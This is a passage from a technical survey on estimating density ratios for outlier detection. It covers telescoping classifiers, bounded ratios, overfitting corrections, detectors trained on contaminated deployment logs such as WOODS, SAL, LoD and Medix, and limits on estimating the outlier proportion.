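It can also become a ranking error if the developer converts the ratio back into p_in. With N(10,1) as the noise, multiplying the wrong data-to-noise ratio by the known noise density gives a bell curve centred at 5 instead of 0, with a total area of 0.000004 instead of 1. Suppose the developer then uses this curve as p_in to detect outliers from N(3,1). The true log-ratio of the outlier density to p_in is 3x − 4.5, which rises with x and has an AUROC of 0.983. The estimated log-ratio is 20.5 − 2x, which falls with x and has an AUROC of 0.017. The ranking is therefore safe only if the developer does not combine the learned ratio with another density.

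In one dimension, the developer would notice that the area is 0.000004, but for images, checking it would require the computation that noise-contrastive estimation was meant to avoid.

### Telescoping

Rhodes and colleagues replace the one easy classification task with several harder ones. They put intermediate distributions p₁, …, p_(m−1) between the two ends, p₀ and p_m, and use the identity

p_m(x)/p₀(x) = [p₁(x)/p₀(x)] · [p₂(x)/p₁(x)] · … · [p_m(x)/p_(m−1)(x)]

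A separate classifier learns each factor, and adding their log-ratios gives the whole. No formula for the intermediate densities is necessary, only samples, which come from mixing a random pair of inputs from the two ends:

x_k = √(1−a_k²)·x₀ + a_k·x_m

with a_k rising from 0 to 1. In the example with outliers at N(10,1), a_k = k/10 produces N(k,1), so each classifier has to separate two bell curves one unit apart. None can be right more than 69% of the time, and plenty of samples fall where its slope matters. The ten log-ratios are x − 0.5, x − 1.5 and so on up to x − 9.5, and they add up to 10x − 50.

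On the narrow and wide bell curves, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. On pairs of correlated normal variables in up to 320 dimensions, telescoping accurately estimated divergences of up to 80 nats, while the single classifier was very inaccurate above 20 nats.

A weakness is that each classifier trains on samples from two neighbouring distributions, but a detector has to evaluate all the classifiers at the same input. To score an input near 0, the last classifier has to extrapolate from samples around 9 and 10. Straight lines extrapolate without error in the example, but a neural network isn't guaranteed to. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, and suspect that sharing most of the network between the classifiers helps.

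A smoother version uses infinitely many intermediate distributions. Choi, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, index them by a time t from 0 to 1 and train one network, instead of many, to estimate how fast log p_t(x) changes with t. Integrating that rate over t gives the log-ratio. With p_t = N(10t,1), the rate is 10(x − 10t), and its integral from 0 to 1 is again 10x − 50. The true rate is unknown in practice, but integration by parts turns the squared error of the network's estimate into averages over samples. Choi and colleagues prove that the method amounts to training classifiers between distributions an infinitesimal step apart. A standard numerical integrator sets how many values of t to evaluate.

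Both groups also modelled MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using noise-contrastive estimation with three kinds of noise. The results are in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one pixel under the fitted density, so lower is better. The results use a separate estimate of the normalising constant rather than the learned one.

| Noise | Noise density alone | Single classifier | Telescoping | Continuous version |
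|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Neural density model | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |

With simple normal noise, the single classifier learned nothing useful about the digits. With copula noise, which matches the data more closely, its density estimate was worse than the noise density it started from. The estimate looked better than the noise (1.33 against 1.40) only because it was computed with the classifier's own learned constant. With a neural density model as noise, the gap between noise and data was small and all three methods worked, but the neural model had already done most of the density estimation.

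The choice of path between the two distributions still needs care. Varying the number of intermediate distributions between 5 and 30 changed the copula results of Rhodes and colleagues by at most 0.03. However, mixing raw pixels instead of transformed ones raised the telescoping figure from 1.23 to 1.33 by a more conservative estimate. Choi and colleagues say it is unclear whether a best path exists, and that their method takes longer to train when the two distributions are farther apart. *Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds* (2024) treats both methods as members of one family in which the path can be chosen freely.

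An invertible transformation of the inputs cannot narrow the gap between the two distributions, as *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) points out. Such a transformation leaves the density ratio unchanged, just as the change of sensor scale did earlier.

### Bounding the ratio

In the running example r(x) has no upper limit, and a few inputs with enormous ratios can dominate a least-squares fit. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* avoids this by mixing a share β of the numerator density into the denominator. With outliers in the numerator, the relative ratio is

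p_out(x) / (βp_out(x) + (1−β)p_in(x)) = r(x) / (βr(x) + 1 − β)

The relative ratio never exceeds 1/β. Because it rises with r(x), it is still an optimal score when it is exact. If β is the share of outliers in the training data, the relative ratio equals the classifier's optimal probability η(x) divided by β, so an ordinary classifier already estimates a bounded ratio.

However, large ratios become hard to tell apart. With β = 0.5, the ratios 7.39, 54.6 and 403 at x = 2, 3 and 4 become 1.76, 1.96 and 1.995. A small estimation error can then reverse the order of two inputs at the top of the ranking, where a detector with few false alarms operates.

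An experiment in the same paper shows both effects. It compared 100 in-distribution inputs with a second sample of 100, of which 5% on average were outliers. The density ratio had the in-distribution density in the numerator. The outliers' centre was always three units from the in-distribution centre. The figures are mean AUROCs over 1,000 trials.

| Dimensions | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
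| 1 | 0.933 | 0.926 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.894 |
| 10 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.859 |

Mixing hurt in one dimension, where the ratio is easy to estimate, and helped slightly in ten, where the smoother function was easier to fit. Removing infinite ratios can't explain the gain, because the second sample was already 95% in-distribution and so the plain ratio could not exceed 1.05.

### When a network memorises its training samples

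Deep networks can fail even when the two distributions overlap heavily and the true ratio is small. Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call the problem train-loss hacking. Recall the least-squares loss for fitting s(x) to r(x):

½ · average of s² over in-distribution inputs − average of s over outliers

A flexible network can output huge values at the training outliers and zero at the training in-distribution inputs, even if the two lie close together. The loss then falls towards minus infinity without the network learning anything about the density ratio at inputs between those points. Capping the output doesn't help much, because the network then outputs the cap at every training outlier.

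Their correction needs a rough upper bound on the ratio. If r(x) is always below 1/C, then p_in(x) − C·p_out(x) is never negative, and neither is

½ ∫ s(x)² p_in(x) dx − (C/2) ∫ s(x)² p_out(x) dx

When the sample version of this difference is negative, the network must be overfitting the sample. Kato and Teshima rewrite the loss so that this difference is a separate term, and replace that term with zero whenever it is negative. The rest of the loss is the average of Cs²/2 − s over outliers, which cannot fall below −1/(2C).

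A network can still reach the lowest possible value of the corrected loss by memorising the training data, outputting 1/C at every training outlier and zero at every in-distribution training input. The benefit of the correction must therefore come partly from how training proceeds. In the version they recommend, the algorithm reverses direction when the difference becomes negative, to push it back up, although they report similar results without this step.

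In their image experiments, the ratio is the in-distribution density divided by the density of a mixed, unlabelled sample, so low values point to an outlier. One class of a dataset is in-distribution and the other nine are outliers. The first two columns below use the same small network and least-squares loss, with and without the correction. The third applies the correction to a different loss.

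| In-distribution class | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, other loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 planes | 0.745 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| CIFAR-10 cats | 0.745 | 0.820 | 0.856 |
| Fashion-MNIST pullovers | 0.944 | 0.976 | 0.980 |
| MNIST zeros | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

These are AUROCs, which measure only ranking, so the memorising had damaged the ranking as well as the values. It had not damaged the ranking on MNIST. Kato and Teshima also report better results than two other anomaly detectors on most classes, but their method used the unlabelled test images during training, which is an easier task than scoring new images.

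Their test on simulated data is less encouraging. It uses two normal distributions whose centres differ by one unit in the first coordinate, with 1,000 samples from each. A constant estimate of 1 for every input would have a mean squared error of e − 1 = 1.72 over the denominator distribution. In 10 dimensions, the corrected network's error was 0.83 with the best of nine values of C, and the uncorrected network's was 1.27. In 50 dimensions the errors were 1.61 and 8.72, and in 100 dimensions 1.63 and 4.85. In these two higher-dimensional cases, the correction greatly reduced the error, but only to slightly below that of the constant estimate.

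### Outliers that are rare and well hidden

Telescoping helps when the two distributions overlap too little, but too much overlap also causes difficulty, particularly when outliers are scarce. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) describes binary classifiers with standard regularisation as the most practical way to learn a density ratio in high dimensions when anomalies are plentiful, but argues that they lose power when anomalies are few and lie among the normal data.

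Their alternative models the log-ratio between a sample that may contain anomalies and a clean reference sample as a sum of a few bell-shaped bumps. The bumps compete for inputs during training, so they settle in different regions where the two samples differ. Each bump affects only its surroundings, and so few bumps cannot memorise a large sample. The method still found statistically significant anomalies in representations with thousands of dimensions.

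Unlike the detectors discussed so far, this method tests whether a whole dataset contains anomalies. To judge significance, Grosso and colleagues repeat the training many times on anomaly-free data and measure how large the fitted log-ratio becomes by chance. A very flexible model fits large differences even between two anomaly-free samples, which makes a real anomaly harder to distinguish from chance variation. When the method finds a difference, the positions of the bumps show which inputs are responsible.

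## What if the only outliers available are mixed with in-distribution data?

The log of a deployed system contains unlabelled real outliers mixed with in-distribution data, so it is a contaminated sample with density p_mix. A developer can still train a classifier to separate clean in-distribution data from the log, and its population optimum ranks inputs exactly as r(x) does. This is true for any outlier fraction π above zero, and the developer doesn't need to know π. However, when outliers are rare, small training errors can greatly reduce the detection rate.

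### Why the ranking survives

Dividing the density of the log by the in-distribution density gives

p_mix(x)/p_in(x) = ((1−π)p_in(x) + πp_out(x)) / p_in(x) = (1−π) + πr(x)

This mixture ratio is linear in r(x) with slope π. When π > 0, it strictly increases with r(x), so it is an optimal score. In the running example with π = 0.1, the densities at x = 3 are p_in = 0.00443, p_out = 0.242 and p_mix = 0.0282. The mixture ratio is therefore 0.0282/0.00443 = 6.36, which equals 0.9 + 0.1 × 54.6.

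The false-alarm rate depends only on p_in, which is the same in both problems, so the developer can still set the threshold on held-out in-distribution data. A 5% false-alarm rate again puts the threshold at x = 1.645. At that point the mixture ratio is 1.26 and r is 3.63, and thresholding either ratio at its own value gives the same detector.

*Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) proposed this reduction to ordinary classification, and *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) developed it further. They contrast this setting with classification from labelled examples of both classes, where extra unlabelled data typically helps only slightly. Here the log is the only source of information about p_out.

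The log can even reveal outliers that look normal individually. In the earlier example with in-distribution data from N(0,1) and outliers packed tightly around zero, r(0) was 10. If a tenth of the log consists of such outliers, the mixture ratio at zero is 1.9, so inputs near zero are nearly twice as common in the log as in the clean sample.

### How errors grow when outliers are rare

Mixing preserves the ranking of inputs by score but shrinks the differences between their scores. In the running example, r is about 400 times as large at x = 3 as at x = 0. Between the same two points, the mixture ratio grows by a factor of 7 if π = 0.1 and 1.5 if π = 0.01.

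To see what this costs, consider a detector with false-alarm rate A and detection rate D. The share of the log that it lets pass is

pass rate = (1−π)(1−A) + π(1−D)

The developer can measure the pass rate without labels. If two detectors have the same false-alarm rate, the first term is the same for both, so the one with the lower pass rate catches more outliers.

Theorem 1 of Blanchard and colleagues makes this an exact equivalence. For any set of candidate detectors and a false-alarm limit α, the candidates with the lowest pass rate within the limit are the same ones that have a false-alarm rate of exactly α and the highest possible detection rate. The theorem requires that π > 0 and that some best detector in the set has a false-alarm rate of exactly α. Allowing detectors to make some decisions at random satisfies the second condition.

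The theorem also covers detectors that are not quite optimal. Suppose the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε, and the pass rate is higher than the lowest possible one by e. Then

lost detection rate ≤ (e + (1−π)ε) / π

With π = 0.01 and no excess false alarms, a detector with an excess pass rate of 0.005 can therefore miss up to an additional half of all outliers. In the running example with a 5% false-alarm limit, the best detector catches 63.9% of outliers and flags 5.59% of the log, while a detector that catches only 13.9% flags 5.09%. In a log of 1,000 inputs, the two detectors flag about 56 and 51 inputs, and chance alone moves each count by about 7.

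Exceeding the false-alarm limit damages the comparison just as much. At π = 0.01, flagging another 0.1% of in-distribution inputs lowers the pass rate by as much as catching another 9.9% of outliers.

Theorem 2 gives a matching result for finite samples. The developer has m clean inputs and n inputs in the log, and chooses among detectors with VC dimension V, a measure of how flexible the set of candidates is. The chosen detector has the lowest pass rate on the log among those whose false-alarm rate on the clean sample is within a small tolerance of α. With probability at least 1−δ,

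lost detection rate ≤ (c/π)(ε_m + ε_n), where ε_k = √((V log k − log δ)/k)

and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the distributions. The bound goes to zero as both samples grow, whatever the outliers look like. But ε_k shrinks only about as fast as 1/√k, so if π falls from 10% to 1%, keeping the bound the same takes roughly 100 times as much data in both samples.

Precision is affected less than the detection rate. Its bound replaces the factor 1/π with 1 divided by the share of inputs that the best detector flags. That share is at least (1−π)α, so with α = 0.05 and π = 0.01 the factor is at most about 20, compared with 100 for the detection rate.

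This assumes that the in-distribution inputs in the log have the same density as the clean sample. When outliers are rare, even a slight drift can matter more than the outliers. Suppose π = 0.01 and the in-distribution inputs in the log come from N(−0.1,1) instead of N(0,1). The log's density divided by the clean sample's is then 1.33 at x = −3 and 1.28 at x = 3, so the classifier ranks an ordinary input at −3 above a likely outlier at 3.

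### When the log may contain no outliers

At π = 0 the mixture ratio is 1 everywhere, and a classifier can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues wanted a method that falls back on flagging rare inputs in this case, without the developer having to know whether π is zero. Their hybrid replaces a small share u of the log with artificial points from a uniform density p_unif, which covers the whole region where in-distribution inputs occur. The ratio becomes

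(1−u)·[(1−π) + πr(x)] + u·p_unif(x)/p_in(x)

If π = 0, only the last term varies, and it rises as p_in falls. If the log contains many more real outliers than artificial points, the term with r(x) usually dominates.

The hybrid works well in the running example when u = 0.01, the artificial points lie between −6 and 6, and data is unlimited. With no outliers in the log, the classifier learns the earlier detector based only on rarity. That detector catches 51.6% of outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate, while guessing catches 5%. With π = 0.1, the classifier comes close to the optimal detector but also flags inputs below about −3.2, which lowers the detection rate only from 63.9% to 63.6%.

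The general guarantee, Theorem 3, is weaker. Let e now be the excess pass rate on the modified log. If π = 0, the detection rate for uniform outliers is within (e + (1−u)ε)/u of the best possible. If π > 0, then for the real outliers

lost detection rate ≤ (e + (1−π)(1−u)ε + u) / (π(1−u))

Increasing u improves the first bound but worsens the second. Even with e = ε = 0, setting u = 0.01 allows a loss of 10 percentage points at π = 0.1, and at π = 0.01 the second bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

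### The test on eighteen datasets

Blanchard and colleagues tested these ideas on 18 standard two-class datasets, treating one class as in-distribution and the other as outliers. They built logs with π = 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Their detector divided the estimated density of the log by that of the clean sample. Both were kernel density estimates, which place a small bell curve on every data point. The density-only detector used just the clean sample. No method had access to outlier labels before the final test, which used inputs from outside the log.

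The table shows AUROCs for four of the datasets. The hybrid here has half as many artificial points as the log has inputs.

| Dataset | Density only | Log, π = 0.5 | Log, π = 0.1 | Log, π = 0 | Hybrid, π = 0.5 | Hybrid, π = 0.1 | Hybrid, π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waveform | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.801 | 0.487 | 0.945 | 0.822 | 0.727 |
| splice | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.630 | 0.523 | 0.921 | 0.584 | 0.493 |
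| heart | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.593 | 0.506 | 0.853 | 0.776 | 0.750 |
| thyroid | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.786 | 0.590 | 0.967 | 0.906 | 0.869 |

Using the log beats the density-only detector on waveform even when only a tenth of the log is outliers (π = 0.1), but the density-only detector is far better on heart and thyroid at the same π. The plain log method had the higher AUROC on 14 of the 18 datasets at π = 0.5, on 8 at π = 0.2 and on 7 at π = 0.1. At π = 0 it was ahead on three, but only because the density-only detector did worse than guessing on those.

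Small samples explain part of this. The test sets of heart and thyroid have 100 and 75 inputs, and half of each went into the log, so at π = 0.1 the log held only a few outliers. Blanchard and colleagues also point to the number of features, since the log helped most on datasets with at least 18. On the two-dimensional dataset banana, the density-only detector scored higher at π = 0.1, 0.924 to 0.891, even though the test set had 4,900 inputs.

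The experiment may understate how useful a log is in high dimensions, because it estimated the ratio by dividing two density estimates. The earlier comparison with direct methods showed that this works poorly in high dimensions.

### WOODS: the same objective in a neural network

Kernel density estimates are of little use for photographs. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, carried the idea over to neural networks with a method called WOODS. A single network classifies images and detects outliers. Training minimises its pass rate on the log under two constraints:

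- The false-alarm rate on labelled in-distribution images must be at most α, which they set to 5%.
- The classification loss must stay below a limit, which they set to twice the loss of the network before this training.

Counting passes and false alarms gives no gradient for training a network, so WOODS replaces each decision with a probability of flagging the input, computed from the network's energy. This probability serves as φ(x) in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, so the pass-rate formula and the reduction still hold. After each round of training, the algorithm raises the penalty for any constraint that the network still violates by more than a small tolerance. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove an error bound for two classes, which again contains the factor 1/π.

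The WOODS training objective doesn't contain π, the fraction of outliers in the mixed data. The WOODS paper leaves out π = 0 on the grounds that there would be nothing to detect, although a developer may not know in advance that the data contains no outliers. But WOODS can fall back on the energy of an ordinary classifier, which already separates some outliers from in-distribution images, much as the hybrid can fall back on its artificial points. A second version, WOODS-alt, learns a separate detection output and has no such fallback.

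The main experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Half of the 50,000 training images kept their labels, and the other half supplied the in-distribution part of a log with π = 0.1. The outliers came from one of five collections, including house numbers, textures and scenes, and the test used outliers from the same collection. With each detector set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, WOODS accepted 11.5% of outliers on average, and WOODS-alt accepted 7.8%. Outlier exposure, which treats the whole log as outliers, accepted 18.9%, and the best detector that did not use a log accepted 59.6%.

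These results are imperfect evidence for the mixed setting because Katz-Samuels and colleagues validated their methods partly on pure outliers, which a developer with only a log wouldn't have.

They also varied π, this time with a large and varied collection of web images as the outliers in both the log and the test. WOODS accepted 45.0% of outliers at π = 0.5, 55.5% at π = 0.1 and 62.5% at π = 0.05, while outlier exposure accepted 53.7%, 72.2% and 75.3%. When the log contained only outliers, outlier exposure did slightly better, accepting 44.3% compared with 45.6% for WOODS, so the advantage of WOODS seems to come from how it handles the mixing.

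### Filtering the log first

Later methods try to pick the outliers out of the log before training the detector, which eases the problem of small π. In the running example with π = 0.01, suppose a filter flags every input with r(x) above a threshold that 5% of in-distribution inputs exceed. Outliers then make up 11% of the flagged inputs, compared with 1% of the full log.

Filtering also discards information. The filtered sample contains nothing below the filter's threshold, so an unrestricted classifier trained on it would give the same score to every input below it. In the running example, this lowers the best AUROC from 0.921 to 0.80. A real network's output varies more smoothly, so AUROC probably drops less in practice.

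**SAL**, from Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, uses gradients to select likely outliers from the log. It first trains a classifier on the labelled images. For each input in the log, it treats the predicted class as correct, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and subtracts the average gradient of the labelled images. It then finds the single direction along which the remaining gradients are largest overall, and scores each input by the squared length of what remains of its gradient along that direction. Inputs that score above a threshold, which about 95% of labelled images stay below, become the outlier examples for a two-way classifier.

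The filter doesn't use π, but it relies on outliers having large gradients in a common direction. Du and colleagues prove that it misses few outliers if the samples are large, the classes are easy to learn and the log differs enough from the in-distribution data. Their bound for the final classifier includes a term proportional to

(1−π)/π · (lowest achievable classification loss)

More data does not shrink this term. The factor (1−π)/π is 9 at π = 0.1 and 99 at π = 0.01, so when outliers are rare, the guarantee is useful only if the classification loss can be almost zero. Theorem 2 of Blanchard and colleagues has no such term.

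With CIFAR-100 and textures as outliers, the filter missed 30% of the outliers in the log and wrongly selected 3.7% of the in-distribution images. At π = 0.1, about two thirds of the selected images would be outliers. Even so, the resulting detector accepted only 1.9% of outliers on average over the five collections. Replacing the filter with an earlier gradient score raised that figure to 23.8%.

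*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) labels the entire log as one extra class and trains an ordinary classifier on it together with the labelled images. The extra label is right for real outliers, but the log's in-distribution images keep a higher loss because they look like labelled images from other classes. A clustering algorithm then splits the log into two groups by average loss, and the low-loss group supplies the outlier examples. The developer needs neither π nor a filtering threshold.

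Geng and colleagues attribute the gap in losses to networks learning correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. The mixture ratio gives a second explanation. With equal weight on the two samples, the optimal probability of the extra class is the mixture ratio divided by one plus the mixture ratio. In the running example with π = 0.1, this probability is 0.86 at x = 3 and 0.48 at x = 0, which gives losses of 0.15 and 0.74. A lower loss would therefore indicate a higher r(x) even without memorising. If a network memorised the log completely, its loss would be near zero on every input and the gap would disappear.

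The clustering step always forms two groups, so it would label some inputs as outliers even in a log that had none. The lowest proportion of outliers in Geng and colleagues' main experiments was 0.1. They also built a harder benchmark, in which outliers are usually other classes from the same dataset. On that benchmark, at π = 0.1, LoD accepted 13.4% of outliers on average, compared with 19.2% for SAL and 37.9% for WOODS.

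*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) also uses gradients, but takes the median of the log's gradients, separately for each weight. It then measures how far this median lies from the average gradient of the labelled images. The algorithm repeatedly removes the inputs whose absence would bring the median closest to that average, and stops when further removals make little difference. The removed inputs become the outlier examples.

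A median is stable only while outliers are a minority, and the theory of Abbas and colleagues reflects this. It covers an ideal filter that keeps exactly as many inputs as the log has in-distribution ones. With unlimited data, this filter discards at most a share π/(1−π) of the in-distribution inputs. Even a random selection of the same size satisfies this bound, so the bound doesn't support using medians. The filter keeps at most a share (1−π)/(2π) of the outliers, plus a term that is small if the outliers' gradients are far from the average. The first bound reaches 100% at π = 0.5, the proportion in the main experiments, and the second exceeds 100% when π is below one third. Support for the method therefore has to come from the experiments.

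The next table compares the average share of outliers accepted on CIFAR-100. Each log contained outliers from the collection used in the test. The WOODS row shows the figures that later papers quote. At π = 0.1, these are the figures for WOODS-alt.

| Method | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 18.9% | 14.3% |
| WOODS | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| SAL | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| LoD | 1.6% | 1.1% |
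| Medix | – | 5.4% |

Abbas and colleagues report that Medix outperforms existing methods in every case, but their main tables leave out SAL and LoD, which both did better in Geng and colleagues' experiments with the same proportion of outliers. The comparison is not exact, because Abbas and colleagues mixed outliers into the dataset as a whole instead of fixing their share in each training batch. They also chose some of Medix's settings to maximise detection performance, which again requires labelled outliers.

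### When the test outliers come from somewhere else

A log is most useful if future outliers resemble past ones. The main results for SAL, LoD and Medix all assume that they do. Abbas and colleagues also report outperforming their baselines by a large margin when the test outliers come from a different source.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues report that, with CIFAR-100 and π = 0.1, WOODS accepted 0.5% of house numbers when the outliers in the log were also house numbers, and 71.7% when they were the varied web images. Over the five test collections, the average rose from 11.5% to 54.3%, not far below the 59.6% of the best detector that didn't use a log.

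The change of source is only part of the reason for this. WOODS also accepted 55.5% of outliers when both the log and the test used the web images, so a varied collection is hard to learn from even when the sources match. The house numbers and some of the other collections are much more uniform, which makes them easy to recognise once the log contains examples.

The same change did less harm with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. The average rose from 3.8% to 9.6%, while the best detector without a log accepted 17.4%.

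## Can the outlier proportion be estimated?

A developer can estimate the outlier proportion π from a log of unlabelled inputs if they also have clean samples of both in-distribution inputs and outliers. If they have no clean sample of outliers, even unlimited data gives only a lower bound on π, unless they assume something more about the outliers. The detectors in the previous section ranked inputs without using π, but a developer needs at least a rough value to know how many outliers get through or how likely a flagged input is to be an outlier.

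### With clean outliers

Take any detector and measure its false-alarm rate A and detection rate D on held-out clean samples. It flags a share (1−π)A + πD of the log, so

π = (share of the log flagged − A) / (D − A)

In the running example, a detector that flags x > 1 has A = 0.159 and D = 0.841. If it flags 22.7% of the log, the estimate is π = (0.227 − 0.159)/(0.841 − 0.159) = 0.10. The same calculation works for any detector with D ≠ A, and such a detector exists whenever the two distributions differ. With a log of 1,000 inputs, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.02.

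The formula uses only the side of the threshold on which each input falls. A method that uses more of the data is to fit a mixture of the two distributions to the log, as du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2016), in *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe. Since p_mix = p_in·(1 − π + πr), the maximum-likelihood fit is the π that maximises the sum of log(1 − π + πr(x)) over the log. Saerens and colleagues (2002), whose method Le, Patra and Ben Taieb (2023), in *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators*, cite for this task, find it by expectation-maximisation:

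1. Guess a value for π.
2. Compute the posterior outlier probability of every input in the log, using that value.
3. Take the average of these probabilities as the new π, and repeat from step 2 until it settles.

In the running example, if the true π is 0.1 and data is unlimited, a first guess of 0.5 falls to 0.28 after one round and then continues towards 0.1.

In practice the probabilities come from a classifier, and they must be calibrated, meaning that 30% of the inputs given a probability of 0.3 must be outliers. The earlier classifier that doubles every log-odds ranks inputs perfectly, but expectation-maximisation with its probabilities settles at 0.16 instead of 0.10. The formula with A and D still gives 0.10, because it uses measured error rates. Both methods assume that the outliers in the log resemble the clean outliers.

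### Why the log alone does not determine π

Now suppose the developer has no clean outliers but knows p_in and p_mix exactly. Let the outliers be half N(0,1) and half N(2,1), with π = 0.2. The log then has density

0.8·N(0,1) + 0.2·[½N(0,1) + ½N(2,1)] = 0.9·N(0,1) + 0.1·N(2,1)

which is also the density of the running example with π = 0.1. No amount of data can separate the two cases. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the same reassignment is always possible. A developer can move any part of p_in over to the outliers, up to the extreme where every input in the log is an outlier and p_out = p_mix.

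The reassignment has a limit in the other direction. If the proportion is π′, then p_mix − (1−π′)p_in is what the outliers contribute, and it can't be negative anywhere. So 1−π′ can be at most p_mix(x)/p_in(x) at every x, and the smallest proportion consistent with the data is

π* = 1 − inf p_mix(x)/p_in(x)

where inf is the greatest lower bound over inputs that can occur in-distribution. Because p_mix/p_in = 1 − π + πr, this equals

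π* = π·(1 − inf r(x))

For π > 0, the two are equal exactly when r(x) takes values arbitrarily close to zero, a condition called irreducibility. In the running example, r(x) = e^(2x−2) approaches zero as x → −∞, so π* = π. With the half-and-half outliers, r never falls below ½, and π* is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to judge: some inputs must be almost certainly in-distribution. With the half-and-half outliers, no input has more than an 89% probability of being in-distribution.

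The condition can fail without contrived mixing. If the outliers of the running example have twice the standard deviation of the in-distribution data, r(x) has a minimum of 0.257 near x = −0.67, and a true π of 0.1 gives π* = 0.074. Zhu and colleagues describe a physical case in which radiation from caesium is the in-distribution data. A gamma-ray detector near a caesium source also records background radiation, which covers a wider range of energies, so there is no energy at which all the radiation comes from caesium.

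The developer also can't check irreducibility directly, because it is a condition on the outliers, which nobody has observed separately. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) therefore assumes that the hidden components are irreducible rather than testing it.

### A lower bound from any detector

Estimating π* does not require finding the minimum of a density ratio. The inputs that a detector passes in the log include all the in-distribution inputs it passes, so

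P_mix(not flagged) ≥ (1−π)·P_in(not flagged)

and therefore

π ≥ 1 − P_mix(not flagged)/P_in(not flagged)

Both probabilities can be measured without labels. The bound is lower than π by π(1−D)/(1−A), which is small when the passed inputs contain few outliers. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best bound over all detectors is π*.

The next table applies this to the running example with π = 0.1. The last column gives the typical chance error when each sample has 1,000 inputs.

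| Flag x above | In-distribution inputs passed | Log passed | Bound on π | Chance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 95% | 89.1% | 0.062 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 0.081 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 50% | 45.2% | 0.095 | 0.04 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.0999 | 0.27 |

The bound is tightest for a detector that passes only the inputs that are most clearly in-distribution, though such a detector would be useless in practice. But a finite sample contains few of these inputs. On the ROC curve for telling the log from the clean sample, the bound depends on the slope at the far right, where data is scarcest. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) estimates class proportions from such a curve, without labelled data from one of the classes.

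To get a bound that holds with a stated confidence, Blanchard and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to the share of the log passed and subtract a margin from the share of clean inputs passed. The margins hold for every candidate detector at once, so the developer can choose the one that gives the highest bound. If the candidates are all thresholds on x and the confidence is 95%, standard margins typically give a bound of about 0.05 with 10,000 inputs in each sample and 0.08 with 100,000. With 1,000, the bound is usually no better than zero. Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, also constructed lower confidence bounds that need no assumption about the distributions.

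A bound above zero is evidence that the log contains outliers, provided its in-distribution inputs have not drifted from the clean sample, but a bound of zero is not evidence that the log has none.

### No upper bound and no guaranteed rate

Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper confidence bound on π can hold for all distributions. Any upper bound that holds for all distributions must equal 1 with a probability nearly as high as its confidence level, even if the outliers satisfy irreducibility. The theorem covers any in-distribution density on continuous inputs, but not inputs with finitely many possible values.

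For example, suppose in-distribution inputs follow N(0,1), and outliers follow the same distribution except that none lies above x = 3.72, a point that one in 10,000 in-distribution inputs exceeds. The ratio is zero above that point, so π* = π. But nine times in ten, a log of 1,000 in-distribution inputs has nothing above 3.72 either, and then it can't be told apart from a log of 1,000 outliers. A larger log would tell them apart in this case, but the outliers could instead be missing from a smaller region.

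Blanchard and colleagues also constructed an estimator that converges to π* for every pair of distributions as both samples grow. But for any estimator and any sample size, some distributions make the average error larger than a fixed constant that does not depend on the sample size. So a developer can know that the estimate will converge, but not whether a million inputs are enough to make it accurate.

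### What later estimators assume

Stronger assumptions give a rate of convergence. Machine-learning papers usually use "mixture proportion estimation" to mean estimating the share of the known component, which here is 1−π. An error in that share gives an error of the same size in π.

*A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation* (Scott, 2015) assumes that some region contains at least a fixed share of in-distribution inputs and no outliers. Later papers call this region an anchor set. A detector that passes only inputs in this region misses no outliers, so the lower bound it gives equals π. The error then shrinks at the rate 1/√min(m,n) for m clean inputs and n inputs in the log. The running example has no anchor set because outliers from N(2,1) can occur anywhere, though only three in 100,000 fall below −2.

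The estimator that Scott analysed is too slow for data with more than a few features. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, developed one that is practical to compute. For a candidate proportion π′, they form

(p_mix − (1−π′)p_in) / π′

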